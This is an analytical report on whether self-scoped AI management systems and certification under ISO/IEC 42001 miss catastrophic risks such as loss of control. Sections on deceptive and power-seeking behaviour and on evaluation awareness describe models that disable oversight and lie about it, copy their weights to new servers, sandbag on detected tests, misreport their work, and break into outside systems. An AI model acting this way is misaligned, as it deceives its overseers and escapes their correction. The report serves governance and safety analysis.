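# Can management systems with self-chosen controls capture catastrophic AI risks?

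## What are self-scoped controls, and which AI risks count as catastrophic?

Self-scoped controls are safety measures that a firm chooses and justifies itself, after deciding which risks to address. A control can be a test, a limit on who may use a system, or an approval step before release. Much of AI governance works this way. A government or standards body tells an AI company to manage its risks systematically, and the company decides which risks to manage, how strictly, and by what means. Meat processors and chemical plants in the United States have worked under versions of this approach since the 1990s. In AI, the approach has difficulty with harms that are improbable but very severe, such as a model that people can no longer stop, because a firm may have no experience of such a harm and no customers who ask about it.

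### Management systems and the plan-do-check-act cycle

A management system is an organisation's documented cycle of policies, risk assessment, controls, checks and corrections. In food safety, for example, the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors in 1996 to adopt a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which Coglianese and Lazer describe in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The plant draws a flow chart of everything that happens to the food after it arrives and identifies what could go wrong at each stage. It marks the points, such as cooking, where staff can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point, it sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature, decides how often to measure it, and writes down what staff will do when a measurement misses the limit. Inspectors may read the plan and records and take their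 own samples, but the plant needs no approval before it starts.

Managers call this loop plan-do-check-act, or the Deming cycle. The flow chart and the limits are the plan, running the line by them is the "do" step, taking measurements is the check, and finding and removing the cause of a bad reading is the act. The plan is then revised and the loop starts again. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), apply the cycle to AI. A developer would document what its system is for and how it could fail or do harm, follow its own procedures for reducing those risks, and keep monitoring it after release. The developer might also have people deliberately attack the model during training, which is called red-teaming.

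The check step in the cycle compares what happened with what the plan said should happen. This is mostly enough for common hazards. If the plant overlooks one, managers will soon hear about sick customers and add the hazard to the next plan. But a hazard that strikes once in fifty years gets no such correction until it strikes, so the plant can follow the cycle faithfully for decades with an incomplete list of hazards.

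### Three choices a firm makes

Writers on risk management usually divide the process into stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses five: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Within these stages, a firm that sets its own scope makes three choices, and a risk can be left out at any of them.

- **The list.** Which risks does the firm consider at all? It settles this when it draws the boundaries of the exercise and identifies what could go wrong.
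- **The tolerance.** How much of each risk will it accept? Risk tolerance is the greatest risk a firm or regulator will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm.
- **The controls.** Which measures will it apply to the risks that exceed the tolerance?

A hypothetical firm sells an AI agent that writes and runs code. It bases its list of risks on what the product is for, and includes buggy code, leaked customer data and outages. The list omits the risk that the agent might hide a failed task from the people checking it, so nobody tests for that. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a firm has to look beyond intended uses when it sets its scope, and they find that most organisations do not consider possible misuses systematically. Even people who think hard about risks can produce a short list. Coglianese and Crum, who favour leaving firms room to choose, suggest asking what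 is the worst that could happen because of the AI. For a chatbot, they answer that it might produce racial slurs or threaten customers. That is probably right for many chatbots, but developers of a very capable model who stopped there would leave loss of control off their list.

Now suppose someone at the firm does write the risk down. Company policy is to treat any risk with a yearly probability above one in a thousand and accept the rest. Staff estimate this risk's probability at one in ten thousand, so the firm accepts it without anyone considering severity. If the harm were 100,000 deaths, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, which hardly any firm would knowingly accept from a coding product. Under a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity, the firm would have had to treat the risk.

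Even if the risk gets past both of these hurdles, the firm may choose a control that does not address it. For example, an employee might read the agent's own summaries of its work each week, but those summaries are unlikely to reveal that the agent is misreporting its work.

The three omissions differ in what an auditor can find. If a risk was never listed, the files contain no record of it. A risk that was dropped because it scored within the organization's tolerance is still recorded with its score, which somebody can dispute. A risk with a useless control is recorded as dealt with, which may be the most misleading of the three.

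### Where management-based regulation fits

Requiring a firm to run a management system is one of several ways to regulate safety. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (US National Academies, 2018) sorts safety rules into four designs, based on whether a rule requires an action (means) or a result (ends), and whether it targets one contributor to the problem (micro) or the problem as a whole (macro).

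| Design | What the firm must do | Example from the National Academies | Common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Take a specified action against one contributor | Install a particular type of valve | Prescriptive |
| Micro-ends | Reach a specified result at one point in the causal chain | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels | Performance-based |
| Macro-means | Manage the problem as a whole | Establish and execute a safety management programme | Management-based |
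| Macro-ends | Avoid the ultimate harm | Avoid a transportation accident | General duty, liability |

Management-based regulation, the macro-means design, requires firms to plan for and manage their risks but lets them choose the specific measures. Firms must analyze their risks and write a plan, but the rules don't require any particular technology or level of safety. The National Academies found that some professionals call such rules "performance-based", although the rules set no performance target.

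Cary Coglianese and David Lazer introduced the term in a 2001 working paper and set out the theory in a 2003 article in the *Law & Society Review*. Earlier scholars had described similar arrangements under names such as "enforced self-regulation". Coglianese and Lazer distinguished management rules from two familiar types by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Technology rules govern how the firm acts, performance rules govern its output, and management rules govern its planning.

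Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation depends on what a regulator can find out at reasonable cost. If the regulator can measure the harm, it should set a performance standard and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, it can choose a good technology and require it. When the harm is hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, neither option works, and it makes sense to make the people who know most about the risk responsible for finding it. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is in this position because the models, their uses and their possible harms vary too much and change too fast for fixed rules. Coglianese and Lazer also argue that requiring firms to analyze risks can make them look for risks they would otherwise ignore, since a firm may reasonably guess that the search won't repay its cost. They call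 these benefits potential. They expect that firms won't carry out costly plans in ways that serve public goals unless the regulator can get them to take those goals seriously in their planning.

The National Academies study concluded that management rules can be valuable for risks that are complex and depend on their setting, as rare, high-consequence events tend to be. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a Regulatory Review article by Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who both worked on the study, reports this conclusion. The obvious alternative, punishing the firm after an accident, is weak in such cases because the firm may believe the accident will never happen, and bankruptcy limits what it can pay if it does. Management rules leave more to the firm's own judgement than other regulatory designs do, yet specialists recommend them for the risks that judgement may be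 most likely to miss.

Management-based regulation varies in how much it leaves to the firm, and it need not involve self-scoping at every step. Under HACCP, the plant identifies its hazards, sets its limits and picks its procedures, but shipping contaminated food is a violation whatever the plan says. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a chemical safety rule in 1992, after the 1984 Bhopal accident had killed more than 2,000 people in India. Under that rule, the government lists the dangerous chemicals and the quantities that bring a firm under the rule, while the firm analyses its own processes and decides on safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer note that Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write a reduction plan but does not require them to follow it.

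### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large or irreversible harm, usually with a low or unknown probability. An unknown probability differs from a low one because there is no estimate to defend or dispute. A form with a single box for likelihood makes it easy for staff to treat an unknown probability as a low one.

The nearest term in European law is "systemic risk", which is tied to the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and covers more than catastrophes. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists several characteristics of such risks: they may unfold faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. The Code names four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people;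 and loss of control.

Loss of control, in wording close to the Code's, is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a graded scale from earlier work. It runs from "deviation", which does little harm and is easy to interrupt, through a "bounded" loss with severe but reversible effects, to a "strict" loss that is both severe and hard to end. Two firms with the same model and the same evidence could therefore list different risks if only one of them counts an agent that ignores a stop command for an hour as a loss of control.

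Loss of control can also be divided into passive and active kinds. In a passive loss, people hand over more and more decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until nobody can follow them well enough to intervene. In an active loss, the system's own behaviour gets around human oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. Active loss is the main test case here because developers can try to look for two model behaviours that could cause it.

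### Deceptive and power-seeking behaviour

Deceptive behaviour is model behaviour that gives people a false picture of what the model is doing or would do. A false report that a safety check has run is deceptive in this sense because it misleads the operator about the model. An invented legal citation is a reliability failure, since it misleads a lawyer about the law. The definition also covers a case that the *Code of Practice for GPAI* mentions expressly, in which a model detects a test and underperforms on it, so that evaluators misjudge what it can do elsewhere. Because the definition concerns outputs and their effects, it can be applied without settling whether a model has beliefs or intentions.

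The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, for example, laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done when the researchers confronted them. These experiments don't show how often models would act this way without such a strong instruction.

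Power-seeking behaviour is model behaviour that gains access, resources or influence beyond what its task allows. The worry comes from an argument called instrumental convergence, which Uuk and colleagues summarise: a system that pursues almost any goal strongly enough will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with nearly every goal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in the same study in which models disabled the oversight mechanism, a model had the opportunity to reach new servers and copied onto them what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Report classes this as persistence, but a spare copy on extra machines is also the kind of resource a power-seeking model would gain.

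The research literature doesn't give firms a probability to assign to such behaviours. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They say explicitly that this grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and for the most dangerous properties, they doubt that any responsible experiment could do much better. Firms can therefore cite the literature in support of either a cautious or a dismissive assessment.

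### Systematically, or only sometimes?

This report refers often to three instruments. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. A firm can be certified under it, and records the controls it has chosen in a Statement of Applicability. The AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Coglianese and Crum say it follows the plan-do-check-act model. A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

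All three leave much to the firm, which raises the question of whether self-scoping omits catastrophic AI risks systematically or only sometimes. A firm omits a risk if it never lists it, dismisses it under a risk tolerance that ignores its severity, or assigns it a control that cannot affect it. A firm that lists a risk, studies it and finds it tolerable on good evidence has not omitted it, though others may dispute the decision.

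"Systematically" means that something in the arrangement itself leads even competent, well-intentioned firms to omit the same kind of risk. The gaps should then cluster among improbable, severe risks and recur across firms, and better training or stricter auditing of the paperwork would not remove them. If the omissions happen only sometimes, they should depend on the particular firm and its regulator, and shrink where both are capable. A fair test also needs a comparison with lists written by regulators, since a regulator can miss a risk too, and would then miss it for every firm at once.

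## How can a certified AI management system leave out a catastrophic risk?

A firm can satisfy every clause of ISO/IEC 42001 and still do nothing about loss of control, because the standard lets the firm decide which risks to list, how much risk to tolerate and which controls to use. An auditor mostly checks that the firm made these choices in the required way and kept records. Some clauses also impose duties that encourage firms to consider a wider range of risks, and a developer worried about catastrophic risk can use them to commit itself to addressing that risk.

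The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), reproduces the full text unchanged. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a dentist with a booking chatbot to the developer of a frontier model, which probably explains why it leaves so much for each organisation to decide.

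An auditor records a nonconformity only when a firm has failed to meet a requirement, not merely because the auditor disagrees with the firm's judgement. Every entry in the right-hand column below is therefore a failure to do something that a clause requires.

| Step | What the firm decides | What an auditor can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Context and scope (4.1–4.3) | Its purpose, whose demands count, where the boundary runs | An undocumented scope, or one that ignores issues the firm identified |
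| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Which risks are acceptable | Missing criteria, or criteria that cannot separate acceptable from unacceptable |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | The method, the list of risks, the scores | Results that a repeat assessment would not reproduce; no look at consequences for society |
| Risk treatment (6.1.3) | How to treat each risk, and how much to leave | A plan that the designated managers never approved |
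| Comparison with Annex A (6.1.3) | Which controls are necessary | No comparison, or a control that the firm's own plan needs but lacks |
| Statement of Applicability (6.1.3) | Which controls to include or exclude, and why | A missing reason, or one that the risk assessment contradicts |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | The method and the timing | No assessment, or none of foreseeable misuse |
| Internal audit (9.2) | The auditors, the frequency, the audit criteria | Auditors who are not impartial; findings that never reached managers |

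### Context and scope

Under clauses 4.1 to 4.3, the firm identifies which issues are relevant to its purpose, which outside parties matter, and which of their demands it will meet through the management system. It then sets the system's scope, which may cover only part of the organisation. A developer could include its customer chat product and leave out the research division where staff train and test new models. If a model first deceived its testers in that division, the management system would not cover the incident. An auditor can object if the written scope ignores an issue the firm identified, but has much less basis for objecting if the firm never identified it.

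Clause 4.1 has one compulsory topic, climate change, and every firm must determine whether it is a relevant issue. A standards committee can therefore make firms consider a subject that many would have skipped, but the clause has no such requirement for loss of control or any other catastrophic risk from AI.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens this to "effect of uncertainty", but under clause 6.1.2 the firm still identifies the risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, which it sets itself.

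ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment.

The hypothetical firm that sells a coding agent has accurate code, private customer data and few outages as its objectives. If the agent could gain access to servers it doesn't need for its task, none of these objectives would suffer, at least at first, so staff who look for threats to objectives might not list this as a risk. Staff who worked from Guide 51 would have to ask whether anybody could get hurt, regardless of the firm's objectives.

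A note to clause 6.1.1 lets the firm choose its definition of risk and mentions Guide 51 as one option, so an auditor can hardly fault a firm for choosing the other. The choice mostly affects which risks the firm lists. Even there the difference can be small, because safety is one of eleven sample objectives in Annex C, and a firm that adopts it would count harm to people as a risk under either definition. Once a risk is listed, the firm must also assess its consequences for individuals and societies, whichever definition it uses.

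### How a risk matrix reverses two risks

Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but sets no number or format. The criteria must support an assessment of impacts, but no clause fixes how much weight a severe impact should get. NIST's published comparison of its own framework with the final draft of the standard matches clause 6.1.1 to the item under which organisations determine and document their own risk tolerances.

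A common way to meet the clause is a 5-by-5 risk matrix. Staff score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then multiply the two scores. Suppose the coding firm treats every risk that scores 8 or more and accepts the rest. The probabilities and losses below are assumptions.

| | Loss of control of an agent | Leak of customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 1 | 4 |
| Severity score | 5 | 3 |
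| Matrix score | 5 (accept) | 12 (treat) |
| Yearly probability | 0.1% | 30% |
| Loss if it happens | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $3 million |

The firm treats the leak and accepts a risk whose expected loss is about 33 times larger. The matrix would still rank the two risks in the wrong order if the figures were somewhat different. With the same two losses, it would rank them correctly only if the yearly probability of losing control were below 0.003%.

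Multiplying the scores is misleading because they are ranks, which don't show how much larger one loss or likelihood is than another. The loss from the agent is 10,000 times the loss from the leak, but this raises the severity score only from 3 to 5. The leak is 300 times as likely, and this smaller ratio raises the likelihood score from 1 to 4.

The matrix also keeps every risk in the lowest likelihood band below the threshold of 8, because the highest severity times the lowest likelihood is 5. If losing control of the agent would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, but the score would still be 5.

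Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The problem is worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms are rarer, a pattern that catastrophic risks fit closely. In such cases, he found, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

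Clause 6.1.2 requires a process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The matrix is consistent, since the same two scores always give the same product. An auditor might object that it isn't valid, but the standard doesn't define validity, and the firm could answer that half its industry uses the same matrix.

The firm could also fix the matrix without breaking any clause. It could treat every risk of severity 5 regardless of likelihood, or it could make each step on both scales a tenfold increase and add the scores, which would rank most pairs of risks correctly. The clause requires a realistic likelihood only "where applicable", so a firm with no basis for an estimate may rank a risk on its consequences alone. The firm chooses to score the likelihood as 1, and it may have its own reasons to prefer a low score.

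### Risk treatment and the Statement of Applicability

Clause 6.1.3 starts from the results of the risk assessment. The firm chooses how to treat its risks and determines all the controls it needs. It then compares them with Annex A to check that it has omitted no necessary control, and adds any it needs that Annex A lacks. Next, it writes the Statement of Applicability, with reasons for including and excluding controls. The firm's designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

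The contents page of the edition from ISO (2023) labels Annexes A and B "normative" (part of the requirements) and Annexes C and D "informative". Secondary sources disagree about the status of Annex A, though *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) also calls it normative. Because Annex A is normative, firms must compare their controls with its list, but under its opening paragraph they need not use all the listed controls and may design their own. Annex B gives guidance on each control, and firms can depart from it without justification even though it is also normative.

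The required check for omitted controls will probably catch an obvious measure that a firm forgot after deciding to treat a risk. But it can only catch controls that the firm's own decisions have made necessary. The coding firm accepted the risk of losing control of its agent, so no control was necessary and the check would not show one as missing. Clause 6.1.3 expressly allows a firm to exclude a control because the risk assessment did not show a need for it.

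A firm may exclude a control that Annex A lists, such as the one on assessing impacts on society (A.5.5). The Statement of Applicability records the exclusion, and an auditor can ask whether the stated reason fits the risk assessment. It is also possible that Annex A has no control for the risk. The firm can then apply all 38 controls, give a good reason for each, and still leave the risk untreated, while the Statement shows no exclusions. To catch this, an auditor would have to think of the risk unprompted and then find a requirement that the firm had broken.

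A note to the definition of the Statement of Applicability makes it a little harder to leave out a risk. The document must reflect all the risks the firm has identified and the controls for them. An auditor should therefore be able to see a risk the firm has accepted, provided that somebody identified it.

### What the annexes offer against deception and power-seeking

Deceptive behaviour, power-seeking behaviour and loss of control do not appear in the controls in Annex A, the guidance in Annex B, or the sample objectives and risk sources in Annex C.

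The 38 controls fall into nine groups, including policies, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data and outside suppliers. Twenty-five of the controls require the firm to document something, and the firm usually decides what the document contains. For example, the control on verification and validation (A.6.2.4) requires a firm to define its test measures and the criteria for using them. The coding firm could comply by testing whether the agent's code runs, and a frontier developer could comply by testing whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

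Annex B comes closer in places. It covers human reviewers with the authority to override a system, "controllability" as a point to consider in development, plans for rolling a system back or switching off features after a failure, and event logs. Some of these would help against deceptive behaviour if the firm designed them for it. For example, a log of the commands an agent ran is a good check on the agent's own account of its work, because the agent doesn't write the log.

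Most of the guidance, however, is about systems that perform worse than expected, and it covers error rates, drifting data and outputs outside the intended range. The security threats it covers are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, which are all attacks by people on a model. It treats false information as a harm to the public, for instance through deepfakes in an election, and doesn't discuss a model that misleads its own operator.

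Annex C lists seven sources of risk. A reader already thinking about loss of control could place it under "level of automation", but that entry is a single sentence on how automation can affect fairness, safety or security. The entry on "technology readiness" is also one sentence, about unknown factors in immature technology. A firm that wants more can turn to ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management that the standard refers to. According to *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an overview by the American standards institute ANSI, that guidance has the same eleven objectives and seven risk sources.

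Early adopters talk about similar risks. In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, a British Standards Institution post, Adams reports six that businesses wanted to control: bias, poor explainability, blind trust in outputs, hallucination, unclear intellectual property, and staff who paste sensitive data into chatbots. None is catastrophic, but this may well be the right list for a firm that buys AI from a supplier or builds it into an ordinary product, so the post is weak evidence about what a frontier developer would list. The same businesses thought that controls should reflect a firm's appetite for risk and that some AI systems need no controls. Those already certified for information security or quality suggested that updating their existing controls would be enough.

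### The impact assessment

A firm is most likely to notice a catastrophic risk it has overlooked when it carries out the assessment required by clause 6.1.4. It must assess how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and it must consider the result in its risk assessment. Because this duty is in the main text, it applies even to a firm that excludes the related controls in Annex A. Dhiman describes the assessment as a requirement for systems with a high potential impact, but the clause contains no such threshold. Clause 8.4 requires assessments at planned intervals and when the firm proposes significant changes, though the guidance in Annex B leaves the firm to specify the circumstances that call for one.

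A frontier developer would struggle to argue that a model beyond human control has no consequences for society, so an auditor could reasonably object to an impact assessment that covered only bias and misinformation. But the developer could reply that loss of control is not an intended use, and that "foreseeable misuse" most naturally means misuse by people. The remaining term, deployment, doesn't obviously include training or internal testing, although the first sentence of the clause also mentions development.

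The firm also only has to *consider* the result. No clause requires it to treat a risk because the public would bear the harm. The coding firm could write a careful page on loss of control, enter the risk in the matrix, score it 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and accept it, though the score would be on record.

### When a developer wants to bind itself

Because firms choose their own controls, a firm can leave out a catastrophic risk, but it can also go well beyond Annex A. A developer could adopt the Guide 51 definition, treat every risk of the highest severity, and add its own controls, such as a test for models that deliberately underperform in evaluations and a separate system that monitors what its agents do. Once those controls are in the treatment plan, clauses 8.1 and 8.3 require the developer to implement them, monitor whether they work, and revise the ones that don't. If managers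 skipped the test to meet a release date, an auditor could record a nonconformity. Annex A also lists a channel for staff to report concerns, and the guidance for it includes anonymity and protection from reprisals.

This is a fair argument for letting firms choose. A compulsory list from 2023 might well have omitted both of those controls, or required a version of the test that newer models had learned to recognise. But a self-chosen commitment is less binding than a rule, because the developer can amend its Statement of Applicability to drop the test openly, give a reason, and still conform.

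The developer with the extra controls and the coding firm that accepted the risk at a score of 5 can hold the same certificate, so outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of firm apart.

### What certifiers check and what a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets fairly strict independence rules for the bodies that audit and certify firms under ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management systems, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called, or outsource the certification work.

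The competence rules require each auditor to have four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least a year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. The team must know all the Annex A controls, and its members must collectively understand risk assessment, impact assessment, data quality and bias. None of the competence rules mentions testing for deceptive behaviour or experience with catastrophic risk. Until the end of 2027, an audit team leader may count three information-security audits in place of the three AI management audits otherwise required.

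Audit teams must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously affect people back to the part of the management system that failed, but this helps only after an accident.

ISO requires the certifier to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier judges that it can't do an adequate audit without the material, the audit must wait until the client grants access. The certifier can therefore block the audit, but the client pays for it.

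In its public description of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO (2025) refers to certifying that an organisation "responsibly manages" the challenges of AI. The certificate proves only that, on the evidence the auditors saw, the management system within the stated boundary met the clauses and the firm had controls matching a particular version of its Statement of Applicability. The certificate must identify that version and state that it does not authorise any label on products or services. It includes no finding that a model is safe. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Stricter private standards such as AIUC-1 leave firms less choice.

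Anyone who wants to know whether a certified developer has controls for loss of control therefore needs to see its Statement of Applicability, and preferably the risk assessment behind it. The firm has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so outsiders have little basis for demanding to see them.

Some large AI companies have certified AI management systems. Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Amazon's certificate covered four named services, including Bedrock, which lets customers use models from several developers. A certificate for services like these need not cover the training of the models. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, notes that accredited certification only began in 2024–2025 and that there is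 still little evidence on adoption.

### What the European adoption changed

On 13 March 2026, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved the text of ISO (2023) as a European standard without modification, so everything above about scope, criteria and controls also applies to the European version. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including every EU member state, had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, but firms remain free to ignore it.

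CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself help a firm show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under Article 40, following a standard gives a firm a presumption of conformity only if the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. The foreword to the European edition names no EU law. Dhiman likewise treats neither voluntary certification nor legal conformity as a substitute for the other. In the United States, Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

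## Why might a firm's own assessment miss deceptive or power-seeking behaviour?

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a firm overlook or accept a catastrophic risk, but a careful firm would presumably not want to. Its assessment could still misjudge the danger of a model that deceives people or takes access it shouldn't have, for three reasons. First, the firm would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Second, there are no past catastrophes to count, so nobody knows how likely one is. Third, much of the evidence comes from the model itself, which may behave differently when it recognises a test.

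### A firm cannot lose more than it is worth

The economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article of that name. A firm can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. Harm beyond that value costs the firm nothing extra, so the firm has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1,000 billion of harm. A control that costs $50 million a year would halve that chance.

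| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $1,000 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per year without the control | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss per year with the control | $500 million | $5 million |
| Yearly saving from the control | $500 million | $5 million |
| Yearly chance of harm above which the control pays | 0.01% | 1% |

The control saves society ten times what it costs but saves the firm only a tenth of what it costs, so a firm that considered only its own money would refuse it. The control would be worth its cost to society if the yearly chance of the harm were above 0.01%, but to the firm only if that chance were above 1%. These thresholds differ by a factor of 100 because the harm is 100 times what the firm is worth. A $10 million data leak creates no such gap because the firm can pay for all of it. The problem therefore affects the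 largest harms but not ordinary ones, as one would expect if self-scoping systematically left out catastrophic risks.

The same arithmetic can discourage the firm from looking for the risk. Suppose a thorough search for deceptive behaviour costs $20 million, and managers are confident that the yearly chance of harm is below 1%. No result they expect would change which controls they buy, so the search is worth nothing to them. Coglianese and Lazer hoped that a legal duty to analyse risks would make firms search, but such a duty helps only if somebody can tell a thorough search from a token one.

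The figures in the table suit a start-up better than a very large company. A firm worth $100 billion would break even on this control, and Alphabet and Microsoft, each worth well over $1,000 billion, could in principle pay for the whole loss. But the victims would have to win in court, and if they could expect to recover only a tenth of their losses, even those two companies would just break even. The theory also covers only the owners' money, but managers and engineers would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else.

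It also matters who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates product accidents from non-product accidents, roughly harm to customers and harm to strangers. Market forces add to the pressure from liability when customers are the victims, but Trout finds that they do much less when a catastrophe harms outsiders. He works for a company that insures AI and favours compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding a gap for insurers to fill, but the distinction is still useful. A user may cancel the subscription if an agent lies about whether it ran the tests, but may get excellent service from an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers.

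Competition further weakens the incentive. Trout points out that safety research has high upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to rivals, while the firms are racing for market share. He also lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the industry's problems. The winner's curse can occur even if every firm is honest. If ten firms estimate the same danger and their estimates vary, the firm with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate is probably too low.

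What companies write shows some sign of this pressure. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's safety framework in which the company said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

Still, competition doesn't stop firms from making sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and the company's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These are large sacrifices for a company in a race, but OpenAI made them after its agents had broken into another company's systems, so the episode is better evidence that firms respond to accidents than that they anticipate them.

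### No catastrophes to count

An insurer can estimate the chance of a warehouse fire because many warehouses have burned. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, and a clean record over a few years is very weak evidence about how likely rare events are.

Suppose ten developers have each run capable agents for three years without a catastrophe, for a total of 30 firm-years. If every firm-year carried the same risk, this record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance of catastrophe above about 10%. To rule out anything above 0.1%, the industry would need about 3,000 firm-years without a catastrophe. The record also can't reliably distinguish the two values in the example above, because the developers would have a 97% chance of a clean record if the true yearly chance were 0.1%, and a 74% chance if it were 1%. Nor are the firm-years alike, because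 developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones.

An honest assessor would record the likelihood of deceptive or power-seeking behaviour as "unknown". If the form requires a number from 1 to 5, as a risk matrix does, the assessor will probably write 1, because nothing has happened and nobody can prove that anything will. An assessor can also easily mistake "unproven" for "improbable" when reading the research, for instance by treating Uuk and colleagues' grade of "weakly plausible" as a probability.

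A firm can also write rules that give less scrutiny to behaviours it cannot measure well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which bring testing and safeguards at set thresholds, and Research Categories, which mainly bring further study. To be tracked, a capability must meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it with tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. The more a behaviour distorts test results, the harder it is to meet this criterion. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five, but deliberate underperformance in tests (sandbagging), undermining safeguards, and a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources did not.

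However, OpenAI did more than treat these behaviours as improbable. If a model might be sandbagging, the framework's suggested response is to find a way around it or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. The company also accepts in a footnote that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards before any harm has occurred. It has sometimes acted this way. In August 2026, it applied its strictest security when it had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the highest cybersecurity threshold. A firm can therefore avoid giving a low score because of missing data by treating whatever it can't rule out as present, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

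### The model supplies the evidence

Unlike a pressure gauge, a language model can behave differently during an inspection. Suppose a model misreports its work in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks it classifies as likely tests. If it classifies 80% of tests this way and treats the rest like real tasks, testers would measure a rate of about 1.1%. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be far below 5%.

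Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. Given one random test and one random real interaction, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which matters because loss of control seems most likely to start with agents.

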